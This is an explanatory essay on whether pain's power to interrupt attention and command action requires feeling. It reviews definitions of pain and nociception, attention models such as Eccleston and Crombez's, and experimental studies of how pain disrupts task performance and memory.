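# Pain as an Interrupt and as a Command: Whether a Signal That Overrides Other Goals Has to Be Felt

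## Nociception, pain, feeling and interrupts

Pain is the unpleasant experience that usually comes with injury or the threat of injury, and people find it very hard to ignore. Psychologists who study attention model it as an interruption of whatever a person is doing. A small group of philosophers, the imperativists, hold that a pain is at least partly a command to protect some part of the body. Both accounts are meant to explain pain's influence over behaviour, but they leave open whether a signal with that influence has to be felt or only has to be handled first.

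### A hand on a hot pan

A cook who is thinking about something else grabs an iron pan just out of the oven. Several things happen in the next second or so, and people usually lump them together as "it hurt".

Heat-sensitive nerve endings in the palm start to fire at about 38 to 42 °C, while proteins in the tissue start to break down at about 45 °C, according to *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior* (Morrison, Perini and Dunham, 2013), a review that treats pain more as a problem of action than as a kind of sensation. The firing therefore signals a risk of damage and can begin before any damage occurs. *Somatotopic Representation of Second Pain in the Primary Somatosensory Cortex* reports that two kinds of nerve fibre carry the signal from the skin, thinly insulated Aδ fibres at roughly 15 metres a second and uninsulated C fibres at roughly 1 metre a second. Over a metre of nerve,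 the signal takes about a fifteenth of a second in Aδ fibres and a second in C fibres, which is why one burn can be felt twice, first as a prick and then as a slower burning.

Meanwhile the hand has come off the pan through the nociceptive withdrawal reflex, whose basic circuit runs through the spinal cord and doesn't need the brain. By convention, researchers have counted muscle responses as pain-related only from about 90 milliseconds after the stimulus, though *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses* describes plenty of earlier ones. In other experiments, with painful laser pulses on the back of the hand, an early brain response specific to bodily sensation peaks at around 160 milliseconds. A larger one follows at 200 to 350 milliseconds and looks much like the brain's response to any sudden sight or sound. These figures don't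 establish whether the reflex comes before the feeling, because they come from different set-ups and nobody knows whether an electrical peak marks the start of pain. Morrison and colleagues cite more direct evidence that anaesthetised animals still pull away from heat and pressure. If anaesthesia abolishes experience, as surgeons and their patients trust it does, the reflex can run without any.

The cook has also lost their train of thought. The palm hurts, and the other hand has closed around the burnt one. Scientific American's *Why We Reflexively Self-Grab When Wounded* describes this habit in people who have brushed against a hot stove. The urge to guard the hand can last well after the heat has gone, and the cook may reach for things with the other hand for the rest of the evening.

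The case includes nerve signals, a withdrawal, an interrupted train of thought, a felt hurt and an urge to protect. Because these usually occur together, it is easy to attribute the effects of one to another.

### Nociception and pain

Nociception is the nervous system's detection and transmission of harmful or potentially harmful stimulation. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), whose vocabulary most of the field uses, defines it as "the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli". Neither definition requires an experience. *Nociception versus Pain*, a teaching page from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gives the example of a patient under general anaesthesia whose heart rate and blood pressure rise during surgery. The patient's nervous system detects the harmful stimulation, but the patient is not in pain.

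The same page also gives the opposite case, a person who has pain after a stroke without nociception. But Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, argue that nociception is necessary but not sufficient for pain, and they cite a review that found no confident demonstration of pain without it. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because they also want to widen "nociception" to include immune activity around the nerves. Both sides agree that nociception can occur without pain, which matters more here than their dispute.

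Pain is the experience that nociception usually causes. Since 2020, IASP has defined it as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with, or resembling that associated with ..." The phrase "or resembling that associated with" means the definition covers people whose pain has no injury that a doctor can find. IASP's task force explained that the mention of tissue damage distinguishes pain from other unpleasant experiences such as nausea, itch and dizziness. According to two of the six notes accompanying the definition, pain should not be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone, and a human or an animal unable to communicate may still be in pain.

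A state is felt, or phenomenally conscious, when there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. Bain (2011), in *The Imperative View of Pain*, a critical study of the command theory, calls what an experience is like its "phenomenal character". The cook's pain from the burnt palm has a phenomenal character, but the rise in the patient's blood pressure on the operating table, as far as anyone can tell, does not.

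Unpleasantness is narrower than feeling. It is the way a pain feels bad, as distinct from where it is, how strong it is, and whether it stabs or throbs. Some patients seem to perceive these other features without the unpleasantness. *Toward a Neurophysiology of Pain* (Casey, 1969) described people with damage to the frontal lobes or the thalamus, and people with pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which patients report pain but do not mind it. They may still recognise a pinprick as sharp, say where it is and judge which of two pricks is stronger, but they lack the distress and the strong drive to get away. Under the IASP definition, an experience that is not unpleasant is not pain, even if the patient calls it pain. Philosophers still disagree about whether to accept the definition or the patient's report.

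### What the definition omits

IASP's definition of pain does not mention two parts of the kitchen example, the interrupted train of thought and the urge to do something about the hand. Eccleston and Crombez (1999) made this complaint about the earlier definition in *Pain Demands Attention*, the paper behind the attention model. They wrote that the definition covered the experience and how people put it into words, but did not stress that pain "interrupts attention and behavior and urges one to act". The 2020 revision replaced the reference to verbal description but did not add interruption or the urge to act.

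Pain's power to motivate and disrupt was already known when IASP adopted its first definition in 1979. Ten years earlier, Casey had opened his paper by crediting pain with a special capacity to "tap motivational drives, disrupt thought and behavior, and influence feeling or affect". The task force that later revised the definition came close to including the urge to act. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, recount that their 2019 draft had "aversive" in place of "unpleasant". They took "unpleasant" to mean that pain feels bad, and "aversive" to mean that it also changes what the creature is motivated to do. When they put the draft out for comment, 808 people in 46 countries replied, split almost evenly between satisfied and dissatisfied. Some objected that lay readers would not understand "aversive" and that it was hard to translate. Another objection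 was that people, such as athletes, do not always avoid pain. The task force thought both words applied and went back to the simpler "unpleasant".

So the omission does not imply that pain and action are unconnected. Raja and colleagues even list a rival definition that includes the connection. In 2011, Wright defined pain as an unpleasant sensation that evolved to motivate behaviour which limits tissue damage or helps recovery. That covers the guarding of the hand but not the lost thought. A definition that has to apply to newborns, people with chronic pain and most of the animal kingdom should probably be short, but an account of the two features of most interest here then has to come from elsewhere.

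### Interrupts, and three ways to override one

An interrupt is a signal that suspends current activity and transfers control to another process. The term comes from computing, but a doorbell is a familiar example. When it rings, a woman who is reading marks her page, answers the door, and then returns to her book. A letter on the mat is not an interrupt, because it has no effect until she happens to look at it. When several demands compete, the one with the highest priority gets control. In most homes, for example, a screaming child has priority over the doorbell.

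She can also disconnect the bell for the afternoon, which makes it a maskable interrupt, one that the receiving system can block or postpone. The fire alarm in a large block of flats is closer to non-maskable, because no switch in her flat will stop it. Engineers reserve the term "non-maskable" for interrupts that a system cannot block in the ordinary way, though cutting the wires would still stop nearly any of them.

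Whether pain is more like a doorbell or a fire alarm depends on what counts as overriding it, and "override" is ambiguous. People say that pain overrides other goals, meaning that it has higher priority. They also say that a determined person can override pain, which may mean any of three things.

BBC Science Focus' *What is pain?* describes how someone might lift a pan before realising how hot it is, then hold on until there is somewhere safe to put it. The person still has the urge to let go but does not act on it. This fits Bain's formulation of the claim that pains by their nature motivate, on which someone in pain always has at least an urge to act but may sit still.

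The cook may instead keep the pain out of attention, so that the nerves in the palm go on firing but the interruption is faint or never happens. The body has some means of doing this. McGill Reporter's *Jeffrey Mogil on Melzack and Wall's Gate Control Theory* describes a 1965 model of pain processing in which signals from the brain could pass down to the spinal cord and damp the pain signals there. Evidence for such a pathway followed within a few years, and morphine acts through it. The BBC's cook also seems to keep the pain out of attention, since the article has the person "block the pain" while carrying the pan. Blocking the pain is a separate achievement from carrying the pan, because someone could carry it just as far with the pain at full strength and all their attention on it.

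The last possibility is to switch off the source. A local anaesthetic injected into the burnt palm stops the nerve endings from firing, and then there is no demand left to resist or ignore. (Letting go of the pan removes the heat, but that is obedience.)

Overriding pain can mean acting against it, switching off its source, or keeping it out of attention. People can act against pain, as they do when they finish races on bad knees. The right drug can switch off its source, but nobody can do so just by deciding to. Whether pain is non-maskable depends on whether it can be kept out of attention, which is a question for experiment. These senses vary independently, so an interrupt could be impossible to mask but easy to defy.

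### One ankle in two moods

An interrupt need not carry any instructions. A fire alarm, for example, stops a meeting, but the exit route is on a notice on the wall. Philosophers who ask what a pain conveys beyond the interruption disagree about whether it is more like a statement or a command.

An experience has indicative content if, like the sentence "Your ankle has a torn ligament," it describes how things are and can be true or false. An experience has imperative content if, like "Keep your weight off that ankle," it gives a command, which a person can obey or disobey but which it would make no sense to call false.

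Bain explains the indicative view by comparing pain with sight. A coin looks round, and the experience is accurate if the coin is round. Similarly, a pain in the left foot represents the foot as being in some disordered state, and it is inaccurate if the foot is fine and the trouble lies elsewhere in the body. Bain concedes that descriptions do not obviously move anyone. A person who sees a large cube in the way will walk around it only if they want to get past. But the pain of a finger in a flame seems to move a person without any further desire, and imperativists such as Colin Klein and Richard Hall take this as a reason to think that the pain's content includes a command.

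### What is left for feeling to do

The IASP defines pain as an experience, so unfelt pain is a contradiction in terms. This settles how the word is used, but leaves open whether a signal could do everything pain does for the cook, interrupting their train of thought and making them protect their hand, without being felt.

Nothing in the idea of an interrupt requires that it be felt. A doorbell or a fire alarm can interrupt people, and nobody supposes that either device feels anything. Imperative content does not obviously require feeling either, since a written order is an imperative and paper has no experiences. The withdrawal reflex is a closer comparison with pain, because it takes control of a limb in an animal under anaesthetic. But it controls only the limb, and it is much less clear whether an unfelt signal could take over the attention and plans of a whole creature.

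Morrison and colleagues report that electrical stimulation of the posterior insula, a region folded deep in the side of the brain, can make people feel pain. Stimulation of the anterior cingulate cortex, near the midline, produces no pain, but people report a feeling of urgency. This is evidence that urgency can occur without pain, but not that it can occur without being felt, because the patients felt the urgency and told the researchers about it.

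If a signal already has enough priority to stop other activity, it is unclear what feeling adds. Feeling may be the priority itself, so that for a pain to be felt is just for it to override what the creature is doing. It may instead add something that priority alone does not supply. Or it may be a by-product of the mechanism that interrupts the activity and play no part in the interruption.

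## How pain takes over attention

The standard psychological account of how pain interrupts thought is the model Eccleston and Crombez published in 1999. Many researchers had studied how distraction might push pain out of attention, which assumes that pain is already there. Eccleston and Crombez thought pain research had skipped the question of how it gets there in the first place.

### Allport's problem

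They started from a problem that Alan Allport, a psychologist of visual attention, set out in 1989. People have several possible goals at once, in surroundings that are partly unpredictable and can change suddenly. They need to stay with one activity to get anything done, but they also have to be able to drop it to stay safe. A theory of attention therefore has to explain how people balance, in Allport's words, "the need for continuity of attentional engagement, against the need for its interruptibility".

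*Keeping pain in mind* (Van Damme, Legrain and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of someone so absorbed in an article that they hardly notice the room, but who stops reading when they smell smoke. The reader has to ignore most noises to finish the page, but might burn if nothing could interrupt them. People born unable to feel pain are the usual illustration of why pain needs to interrupt. *Pain and Attention*, a chapter by Van Ryckeghem and Crombez that compares the main models, notes that these people typically accumulate injuries and die early. The illustration is a little loose, because they lack pain altogether and not just its power to interrupt.

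Eccleston and Crombez drew their mechanism from a theory of how people control their actions. Norman and Shallice (1980) suppose in *Attention to Action* that people store each well-learned action as a schema, a routine for carrying it out. An active schema takes control when its activation value passes a threshold. In one of their examples, setting out to drive activates the schemas for steering, braking and accelerating. A red light, say, then matches the conditions that trigger braking, which raises the braking schema's activation. Because braking and accelerating need the same foot, the braking schema also inhibits the accelerating one. Norman and Shallice call this competition "contention scheduling", and it needs no deliberate attention.

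Above the competition between schemas they put a supervisory attentional system, which acts when an action is new, poorly learned, critical or dangerous, or needs planning. It influences the choice of action only indirectly, by adding activation to some schemas and taking it away from others before the competition runs as usual. A schema in control normally stays in control until it reaches its goal, but it can be displaced if a more highly activated schema takes over something the first one needs.

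Eccleston and Crombez drew on the later version of the theory, published in 1986, in which a higher goal can displace the current one at any time. They thought pain was an ideal candidate for doing this because it imposes the goal of self-protection. As far as they knew, nobody had yet worked out the idea for any bodily sensation.

Norman and Shallice deliberately represent priority with a single variable, the activation value, which doesn't measure how anything feels. They also mention people who brush an insect off an arm without being aware of doing so. If they are right about such cases, a stimulus on the skin can control an arm's movement, at least briefly, without the person's awareness.

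### Why not a filter or a budget

In 1958, Donald Broadbent described attention as a filter that lets information through or blocks it according to physical features, such as how loud a sound is. Eccleston and Crombez open their paper with a remark by William James that is hard to reconcile with this model. A faint tapping may go unnoticed among other sounds, but hardly anyone misses it if it is a lover's signal at the window. The sound is the same in both cases, and only its significance differs. Eccleston and Crombez likewise thought that the intensity of pain helps it to interrupt but does not fully explain the interruption.

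The other view was that attention is a limited resource. Each task uses some of it, and performance suffers when the tasks together need more than is available. On this view, a harder distracting task should leave less attention for pain, so the pain should hurt less.

Eccleston and Crombez cite two sets of experiments that went against the prediction that harder tasks distract people from pain more. Hodes and colleagues (1990) had volunteers undergo a painful cold-water test while doing hard arithmetic, easy arithmetic or nothing else. The hard and easy groups did not differ in how they rated the pain or how much of it they tolerated. McCaul and colleagues (1992) ran four experiments with a number-recognition task at three levels of difficulty, and the harder versions did not distract people more than the easier ones.

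Some resource theorists think different kinds of processing draw on separate resources. A task that involves bodily sensation should then compete with pain more than a visual task does. Johnson and colleagues (1998) tested this by having people attend to either harmless warmth or harmless light, and both tasks raised the pain threshold equally. Howard Leventhal wrote an editorial on McCaul's experiments titled "I know distraction works even though it doesn't". He suspected that a task's emotional significance matters more than its difficulty.

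Later tests have mostly had similar results. Van Ryckeghem and Crombez list one study of 12 students in which a harder task reduced pain, and two more recent studies, including one with chronic pain patients, in which it made no difference. They conclude that limited-capacity models do not hold for pain. That seems too strong, because Van Damme and colleagues, who include Crombez, had pointed out that distraction studies generally fail to check where people's attention was. A negative result may therefore only mean that the task was not demanding enough to compete with the pain. Buhle and Wager (2010), in *Performance-dependent inhibition of pain by an executive working memory task*, describe the results as mixed. They also explain that the resource view is appealing because, if distraction reduces pain and pain disrupts difficult tasks, a shared and limited supply of attention would account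 for both. The experiments show that a task's difficulty does not reliably predict how well it distracts from pain.

Eccleston and Crombez define attention as selection for action. People attend to something so that it can guide what they do next, and they attend to pain in order to escape. This proposal doesn't depend on attention being unlimited.

### A burnt tongue at a party

The 1999 model has three principles. First, the urge to escape is intrinsic to the selection of pain by attention, and this link is primitive in both evolution and individual development. Second, pain interrupts attention and behaviour and makes escape the new priority, while the drive to complete the interrupted activity persists. Third, other factors make interruption more or less likely. These include features of the pain, such as its intensity, novelty, predictability and threat, and features of the surroundings,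 such as emotional arousal.

Eccleston and Crombez use the example of a party guest who is listening to a friend's story and bites into food that is too hot. They describe the guest's attention before and after the burn in terms of seven components.

| Component | During the story | After the burn |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The party | The same party |
| Demands | The story, other conversations, the pull of gravity on the muscles | The same, plus a burning tongue |
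| Sensors | Pick up the friend's voice and face, but not the food behind the closed kitchen door | Also pick up the burn |
| Action programs | Following the story has priority, while balancing, shuffling and eating mostly run by themselves | Following the story halts, the guest breathes in sharply, and escape has priority |
| Focal task | The story | The pain, with the story still competing |
| Threat | Dormant | Active |
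| Moderators | No effect | Affect how readily the burn interrupts |

The burn takes over attention mainly because it is threatening. Without a threat, the guest would presumably go on listening, as they did while shifting their weight from foot to foot. The moderators adjust how strongly the burn interrupts. An unexpected burn should interrupt more than a familiar one, for example, and so should a burn to someone who tends to imagine the worst about pain. Signals run in both directions between the sensors and the action programs, so what the guest does changes what they sense, and what they sense changes what they do. This feedback is meant to keep the escape as coherent as the listening was.

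When attention selects pain, an urge to escape may not always follow. People with pain asymbolia seem to be an exception, since they can notice a pinprick without a strong urge to get away. The word "escape" also describes dropping a hot pan but not guarding the burnt hand afterwards, when there is nothing left to escape from.

### The pull of the interrupted task

The guest still wants to know how the story ends. Eccleston and Crombez draw on research, going back to Bluma Zeigarnik in 1927, on the urge to finish an interrupted activity. Pain therefore leaves people with two pressing demands, and the best response is to switch rapidly between them. The guest attends to the tongue, catches a sentence of the story, and goes back to the tongue.

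In 1995, Eccleston gave chronic pain patients a complex task that required them to switch quickly between different pieces of information without any outside cue. Those who reported intense pain made errors in switching. He thought pain was one more demand on attention, and that it interrupts when attention is already shifting. But the experiment compared patients with more and less pain, who may also have differed in some other way that affects switching.

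If this is right, people cope with pain more by getting back to the task quickly after each interruption than by keeping pain out of attention. The override would be partial, because they could not stop the interruptions but could keep them short.

In *Interrupted by pain*, Gatzounis, Schrooten and colleagues extend the model to longer breaks, in which a person stops a task but intends to return to it. One of their examples is a person who leaves a manuscript to walk off back pain. They call the time between the onset of the pain and leaving the desk the interruption lag. During it, the writer can finish a sentence and note where to resume. Relieving the pain is then the goal for a while. When the pain eases or a deadline approaches, a resumption lag follows while the writer remembers what they were doing and starts again.

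People find it easier to resume a task after a longer interruption lag, the time between noticing an interruption and turning to it, because they use the lag to memorise their place. Pain can shorten the lag to almost nothing, particularly in people who fear pain, and someone who was reading may then return to a paragraph they no longer understand. Most of the evidence comes from studies of ordinary interruptions at work, and Gatzounis and colleagues warn that it may not apply to pain, which is threatening and comes from inside the body.

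### Goals that were there first

In the 1999 model, pain brings its own goal with it. Later models give more weight to the goals a person already has.

Legrain, Van Damme and colleagues (2009), in *A neurocognitive model of attention to pain*, distinguish stimulus-driven control, in which pain captures attention involuntarily, from goal-driven control, in which the person's aims help or hinder the capture. As Van Ryckeghem and Crombez summarise the model, goal-driven control depends partly on attentional load, which is how much attention the person has invested in a task, and partly on attentional set, which is the features they keep in mind while searching for something. A tailor feeling along a hem for a stray pin, for instance, is ready to notice anything sharp, including a prick from somewhere else. People with better executive functions, such as inhibiting a response or switching between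 tasks, should be better at resisting capture.

Research on attentional load supports something close to the resource view. In a 2005 experiment by Legrain and others, people counted items on a screen while receiving painful stimuli that had nothing to do with the task. When the counting was harder, the stimuli produced a smaller brain response of a kind that researchers associate with orienting attention. Difficulty made no difference in the arithmetic experiments, but those measured how much pain people reported or tolerated rather than orienting, so the results may be compatible. A harder task might make pain draw less attention without making it hurt less. If so, how strongly a pain interrupts and how bad it feels are at least partly separate, but these experiments differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show this.

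Van Damme and colleagues go further and argue that pain always occurs while someone is pursuing some goal. They imagine an office worker who has a sudden shooting pain. He will probably stop work if the pain is intense or new to him, but less readily if he is finishing an important report before a deadline. Psychologists call this protection of a current goal "goal shielding", and it works by suppressing whatever is irrelevant to the goal. But if the man had surgery for a hernia a year ago and fears that he has injured his back again, dealing with his back becomes the goal. The same process then keeps his attention on the pain, so that he watches for further twinges and shuts out the report.

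Van Damme and colleagues argue that pain motivates people and that people's motives also alter their pain. Wiech and Tracey (2013) reach the same view in a separate review, *Pain, decisions, and actions*. Van Damme and colleagues could not be sure that pain captures attention wholly automatically, because participants in most of the experiments on involuntary capture received painful stimuli repeatedly and may have been monitoring their bodies for the next one.

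In 1999, Eccleston and Crombez called interruption by pain "an inescapable fact of life", with exceptions only for extreme situations such as a threat to life. Vlaeyen, Morley and Crombez (2016), in *The experimental analysis of the interruptive, interfering, and identity-distorting effects*, still described pain as a hardwired signal. But they added that its interruptive effect is conditional, that people can control it to some extent, and that some participants in the experiments do not show it at all. So Crombez, who co-wrote both papers, had come to see pain as easier to mask than the first paper suggested.

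### Four meanings of "attention"

The models are hard to compare because they do not all mean the same thing by "attention". *Attention and pain* (Crombez, 2017), a narrative review, sorts them using four meanings that Allport distinguished. Attention can be a relation between a subject and an object, as when the guest attends to the story. It can be a limitation, so the guest cannot follow the story and the tongue at once. It can be a control system that switches the guest from one to the other. It can also be a bias that favours some information, as when a nervous guest notices every twinge.

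Crombez found that many models describe attention in terms of limits, while few treat it as control and bias, which he thinks suits a motivational account best. The definition affects what an experiment can show. If someone responds more slowly while in pain, the pain has affected the control of their behaviour or used up some capacity. The slower responses alone do not show that the person was attending to the pain in the sense of being aware of it. In *Attention to pain!*, Torta, Legrain and colleagues (2017) similarly count imprecise definitions of attention among the problems that weaken brain imaging findings.

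### Interruption with no escape

The urge to escape makes the party guest spit out the food. The burning fades, and the guest's attention returns to the story. People with chronic pain have no such escape. Eccleston and Crombez say that the interruptions persist even after they have repeatedly failed to bring relief, and propose redefining chronic pain as chronic interruption. In their view, the process is normal, and the problem is that it runs in a situation where escape is impossible.

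Van Ryckeghem and Crombez describe a man called Ruben, whose back has ached for years although doctors can find no damage. He is crossing a park to meet a friend when the pain becomes too much, and he cancels and goes home. If this happens often enough, his life becomes restricted, and less and less competes with the pain for his attention. Signs that pain may be coming, such as a bumpy road for a cyclist, can then become threatening and start to interrupt attention too.

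People with chronic pain naturally try to get rid of it. Eccleston and Crombez think this often makes things worse, because patients keep trying to solve a problem that has no solution and come to see all their other problems as pain problems. Van Damme and colleagues think patients persist because a goal usually stays active until the person reaches it. Someone who will settle only for complete relief never does, so they keep watching for pain. Both groups expect patients to do better by pursuing something other than a cure, though Eccleston and Crombez admitted in 1999 that there was no agreement on how to bring patients to accept their pain.

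If chronic pain involves only the normal process, patients should not be unusually attentive to pain in general. Van Damme and colleagues reviewed experiments on this and found no consistent difference between patients and healthy people. This fits the 1999 model but supports it only weakly, because most of the experiments used words, such as names for pain, and reading a word is not very threatening. Van Damme and colleagues suspect that a real difference exists and the experiments missed it.

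### Selected, but why felt?

Eccleston and Crombez describe each component of their model by what it does. Sensors detect the burn, threat gives it priority, action programs start the escape, and the focal task is whatever currently has control. They write of pain's interruption "into awareness", but they use "awareness" much as they use "focal attention", and never say why a signal that takes over attention should be felt. Norman and Shallice call one mode of action "deliberate conscious control", but they explain it by the supervisory system's effect on activation values, which leaves open why it should be conscious.

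The 1999 paper is also inconsistent about what attention selects. In some places it is "the noxious input", which need not be felt, and in others it is "pain", which by definition is felt. Crombez's 2017 review favours the first reading, since it describes attention as a key process in turning nociception into the experience of pain. The seven components don't settle whether the guest loses the story because the tongue hurts or the tongue hurts because attention has switched to it.

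## How much pain disrupts a task

In 1971, Walker gave students painful electric shocks while they worked on a demanding movement task. The task did not help them tolerate the shocks, but they performed it significantly worse while in pain. Eccleston and Crombez treat this as a lucky find, because researchers at the time were mostly measuring how distracting tasks affected pain.

In the primary-task paradigm, an experimenter gives people a task with right and wrong answers, asks them to concentrate on it and ignore everything else, and causes them pain on some trials. If they respond more slowly or make more mistakes on those trials, the difference measures how much the pain interrupted them. The method doesn't depend on what people say about their own concentration, but it needs a comparison stimulus, because a flash or a buzz can also distract them.

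### Tones, heat and shocks

In 1994, Crombez and two colleagues used the method with students who had to tell 200-millisecond noises from 100-millisecond ones. During the task, the experimenters applied painful heat of 46 °C for five seconds, which none of the students had experienced before. The students had been told to ignore the heat, but they did much worse at the task, more so at the beginning of the heat than at the end.

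Crombez, Eccleston and colleagues (1996), in *The disruptive nature of pain*, used electric shocks instead of heat and examined the timing more closely. Volunteers heard a tone a tenth of a second after a shock began, 1.5 seconds after it began, or a second after it ended, and judged whether the tone was high or low. On comparison trials, they saw a picture of a woman's face instead of getting a shock. The shock disrupted them most just after it began. After 1.5 seconds of shock, they did about as well as on the comparison trials. We would expect this pattern from an interrupt, which has no further function once it has transferred control, but a simple startle could also explain it.

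In *Habituation and the interference of pain with task performance*, Crombez, Eccleston and colleagues (1997) repeatedly gave 24 volunteers the same kind of painful shock. The pain disrupted the volunteers' task less with repetition, but the disruption never completely disappeared. The comparison stimulus was less disruptive than the pain, and its effect also shrank with repetition.

In a much longer test, cited by Eccleston and Crombez, Hardy, Wolff and Goodell repeatedly exposed people to painful heat and measured their electrodermal response, a change in the skin's conductance caused by sweating. The response took as long as 100 days to disappear, and it came back at once if the person had been through some unrelated stress or if the pain became unpredictable. Eccleston and Crombez take this to show how hard it is to separate pain from threat. Because the test measured sweating rather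 than performance, it doesn't show that someone would need 100 days to do a tone task undisturbed. The skin response is also a poor guide to how much something hurts, since it mostly fades when painful stimuli are repeated, while people's ratings of the pain may go up or down.

### Intensity, surprise and threat

Worse pain presumably disrupts a task more. But when Eccleston and Crombez reviewed the evidence in 1999, they knew of no experiment that had varied the intensity of pain and measured the effect on a task. They had to rely on comparisons between patients.

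In the best known of these studies, from 1994, Eccleston gave people with and without chronic pain a number task in which irrelevant information suggested the wrong answer. Patients with intense pain did as well as patients with mild pain and people with none. When he doubled the number of possible responses, so that more wrong answers competed with the right one, the patients with intense pain did clearly worse than both other groups. In *Chronic pain and distraction*, he again found that patients with intense pain did worse on a demanding task, and neither medication nor mood explained the difference. On this evidence, someone can have intense pain and still do an easy task normally, so measured disruption depends on the difficulty of the task as much as on the strength of the pain.

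Surprise makes pain more disruptive. In 1982, Dawson and others found that a shock interfered less with a task if a warning signal came first. But people did worse on the task while looking at a signal that a shock was coming than while looking at a signal that no shock was coming. So a painless signal can disrupt a task by making people expect pain.

Crombez and his colleagues then tried to vary the threat without changing the pain. *Attentional disruption is enhanced by the threat of pain* (1998) describes 38 volunteers who did the tone task while receiving weak shocks. The experimenters warned half of them that a very painful shock would come at some point. Just after a weak shock began, the warned volunteers did worse on the task than the others. Both groups received weak shocks, so the warning must have made the difference.

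How people think about pain also seemed to affect how much it disrupted them. In the first experiment of *When somatic information threatens, catastrophic thinking enhances attentional interference*, Crombez, Eccleston and colleagues tested 44 students, again with weak shocks and a threat of intense pain that never came. The threat disrupted students more if they tended to catastrophize, that is, to expect pain to end in disaster. Crombez, Eccleston and colleagues also studied 40 patients with chronic pain and concluded that attention to the pain depended on pain-related fear (*Attention to chronic pain is dependent upon pain-related fear*). In a 1997 experiment, intense chronic pain impaired performance only in patients who habitually noticed their bodily sensations.

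If these results hold, the same shock gets more attention from someone who thinks it may be the start of something worse, so the strength of the signal from the skin does not by itself determine its priority. But the groups were small, and most of the experiments came from the two people who had proposed the model.

### Nine milliseconds

Gong, Fan and Luo (2019), in *Does experimentally induced pain affect attention?*, tried to estimate the size of the effect in healthy people. They found eight usable studies among 1,325 records. They divided attention into alerting (staying ready for a target), orienting (moving attention to a place) and executive attention (resolving conflicts between thoughts or responses), and compared response times with and without pain.

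| Kind of attention | Average change with pain | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerting | 9.0 ms slower | 4.0 to 14.1 ms slower | 2 |
| Orienting, after a cue in the right place | 7.0 ms faster | 14.4 ms faster to 0.3 ms slower | 5 |
| Orienting, after a cue in the wrong place | 7.1 ms slower | 0.7 ms faster to 14.9 ms slower | 5 |
| Executive | 4.7 ms faster | 68.9 ms faster to 59.5 ms slower | 2 |

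Only the alerting effect is statistically clear, and it is small, at nine milliseconds. People take a few hundred milliseconds to respond to a target on a screen, so nine more would make no practical difference to most activities. The figure may also be less certain than it looks, because it combines seven comparisons from two studies, and one study seems to have supplied six of them by dividing the same people's response times into fast, middling and slow under two strengths of pain.

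The orienting results fit the idea that pain draws attention to a place and makes it harder to shift attention away. In four of the five studies, however, the "pain" was a cue on a screen that people had learned to associate with a painful stimulus, so these studies, like the experiment with the warning, are partly about the threat of pain.

The executive result is almost uninformative, because the interval covers both a serious slowing and a serious speeding up. Cheng and others, who ran one of the two studies, had sorted people into those whose performance suffered under pain and those whose performance improved. Averaging the two groups hides both effects. (Since Cheng's team sorted people by how pain affected them, it isn't surprising that the groups then differed.)

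Gong and colleagues judged all eight studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because the experimenters did not explain how they recruited participants. None of the experimenters reported calculating in advance how many participants they needed. Gong and colleagues still call the evidence for effects on alerting and orienting "moderate", which seems generous.

### Doing the task but forgetting it

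A larger analysis gives a clearer result, though for memory rather than speed. *The effects of experimental pain on episodic memory and its top-down modulation* (Kaur, Bingel and colleagues, 2024) pooled eight studies from the researchers' own laboratory, covering 247 healthy people. They registered their plan beforehand and included unpublished studies, which makes it less likely that they counted only the successful ones.

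Each participant saw faint pictures and pressed a button to say whether they showed something living or non-living. Only some pictures came with a painful stimulus. Afterwards, in a surprise test without pain, the participant saw all the pictures again, mixed with an equal number of new ones, and had to say which were old.

Kaur and colleagues scored this memory test with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how well someone can tell old pictures from new. Counting correct "old" answers would not be enough, because a person could get them all right by calling everything old. The measure therefore sets hits, which are old pictures correctly called old, against false alarms, which are new pictures wrongly called old:

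d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who is guessing has equal rates of hits and false alarms, which gives a d′ of 0, while a d′ of 3 means performance is close to perfect.

The average was 1.12 for pictures that people had seen without pain and 0.90 for pictures they had seen with it. Suppose someone wrongly calls 30% of new pictures old. They would then recognise about 72% of the pictures from the pain-free trials, but only about 65% of those from the painful ones. The published effect size is d = 0.70, which is medium to large, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 1.29. The true effect could therefore be slight or very large. (Dividing the drop of 0.22 by the spread between participants gives only about 0.4.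 The higher figure presumably reflects the statistical model, which also lets the effect vary from study to study.)

Pain made no reliable difference to performance on the sorting task. People were right about 90% of the time with or without pain, and they were on average 29 milliseconds faster in pain, which may be due to chance. Nearly all the evidence of interruption that Kaur and colleagues found came after the sorting task. They think the task was too easy for pain to disrupt, which agrees with what Eccleston found in patients.

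The pooled data also give reason to doubt some of the moderators. Participants expected pain to make them worse at the sorting task, but pain did not impair memory for the pictures more in those who expected this more strongly. Neither fear of the coming pain nor catastrophizing made a significant difference. Kaur and colleagues point out that healthy volunteers in a safe laboratory have little to fear, that they varied little in how much they catastrophized, and that none of the studies was large enough to test these influences well. In the 1998 experiments, by contrast, the researchers deliberately frightened people. The pooled analysis is therefore consistent with an effect of threat, but it suggests that ordinary differences in fear matter little when people have not been warned.

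### Longer pain and patients' pain

Most of these stimuli lasted no more than a few seconds. *Phasic and Tonic Pain Differentially Impact the Interruptive Function of Pain* (Sinke, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) compared 2 seconds of painful heat with 18 seconds. The 34 volunteers watched a rapid stream of letters, pressed a button at each "A" and then reported how many there had been. In the session with brief pain, they detected 85.8% of the targets on pain-free trials and 83.3% on painful ones. In the session with long pain, the figures were 82.2% and 80.3%.

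Pain lowered participants' scores by about two percentage points whether it was brief or long, so long pain did not have the larger immediate effect that Sinke and colleagues had predicted. Participants did worse throughout the long session, including on trials without pain. They may have been bracing for the next 18 seconds of heat, since they never knew which kind of trial was coming, or tired from the longer runs of letters.

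Kaur and colleagues' pooled figure also cannot show whether disruption depends on where the pain comes from. It combines heat on the arm, electrical pulses on the hand, face or back, and, in one study of 30 people, pressure from a balloon in the rectum. The experimenters in that study matched the visceral pain with heat on the skin for unpleasantness, but the pooled analysis counts both simply as "pain".

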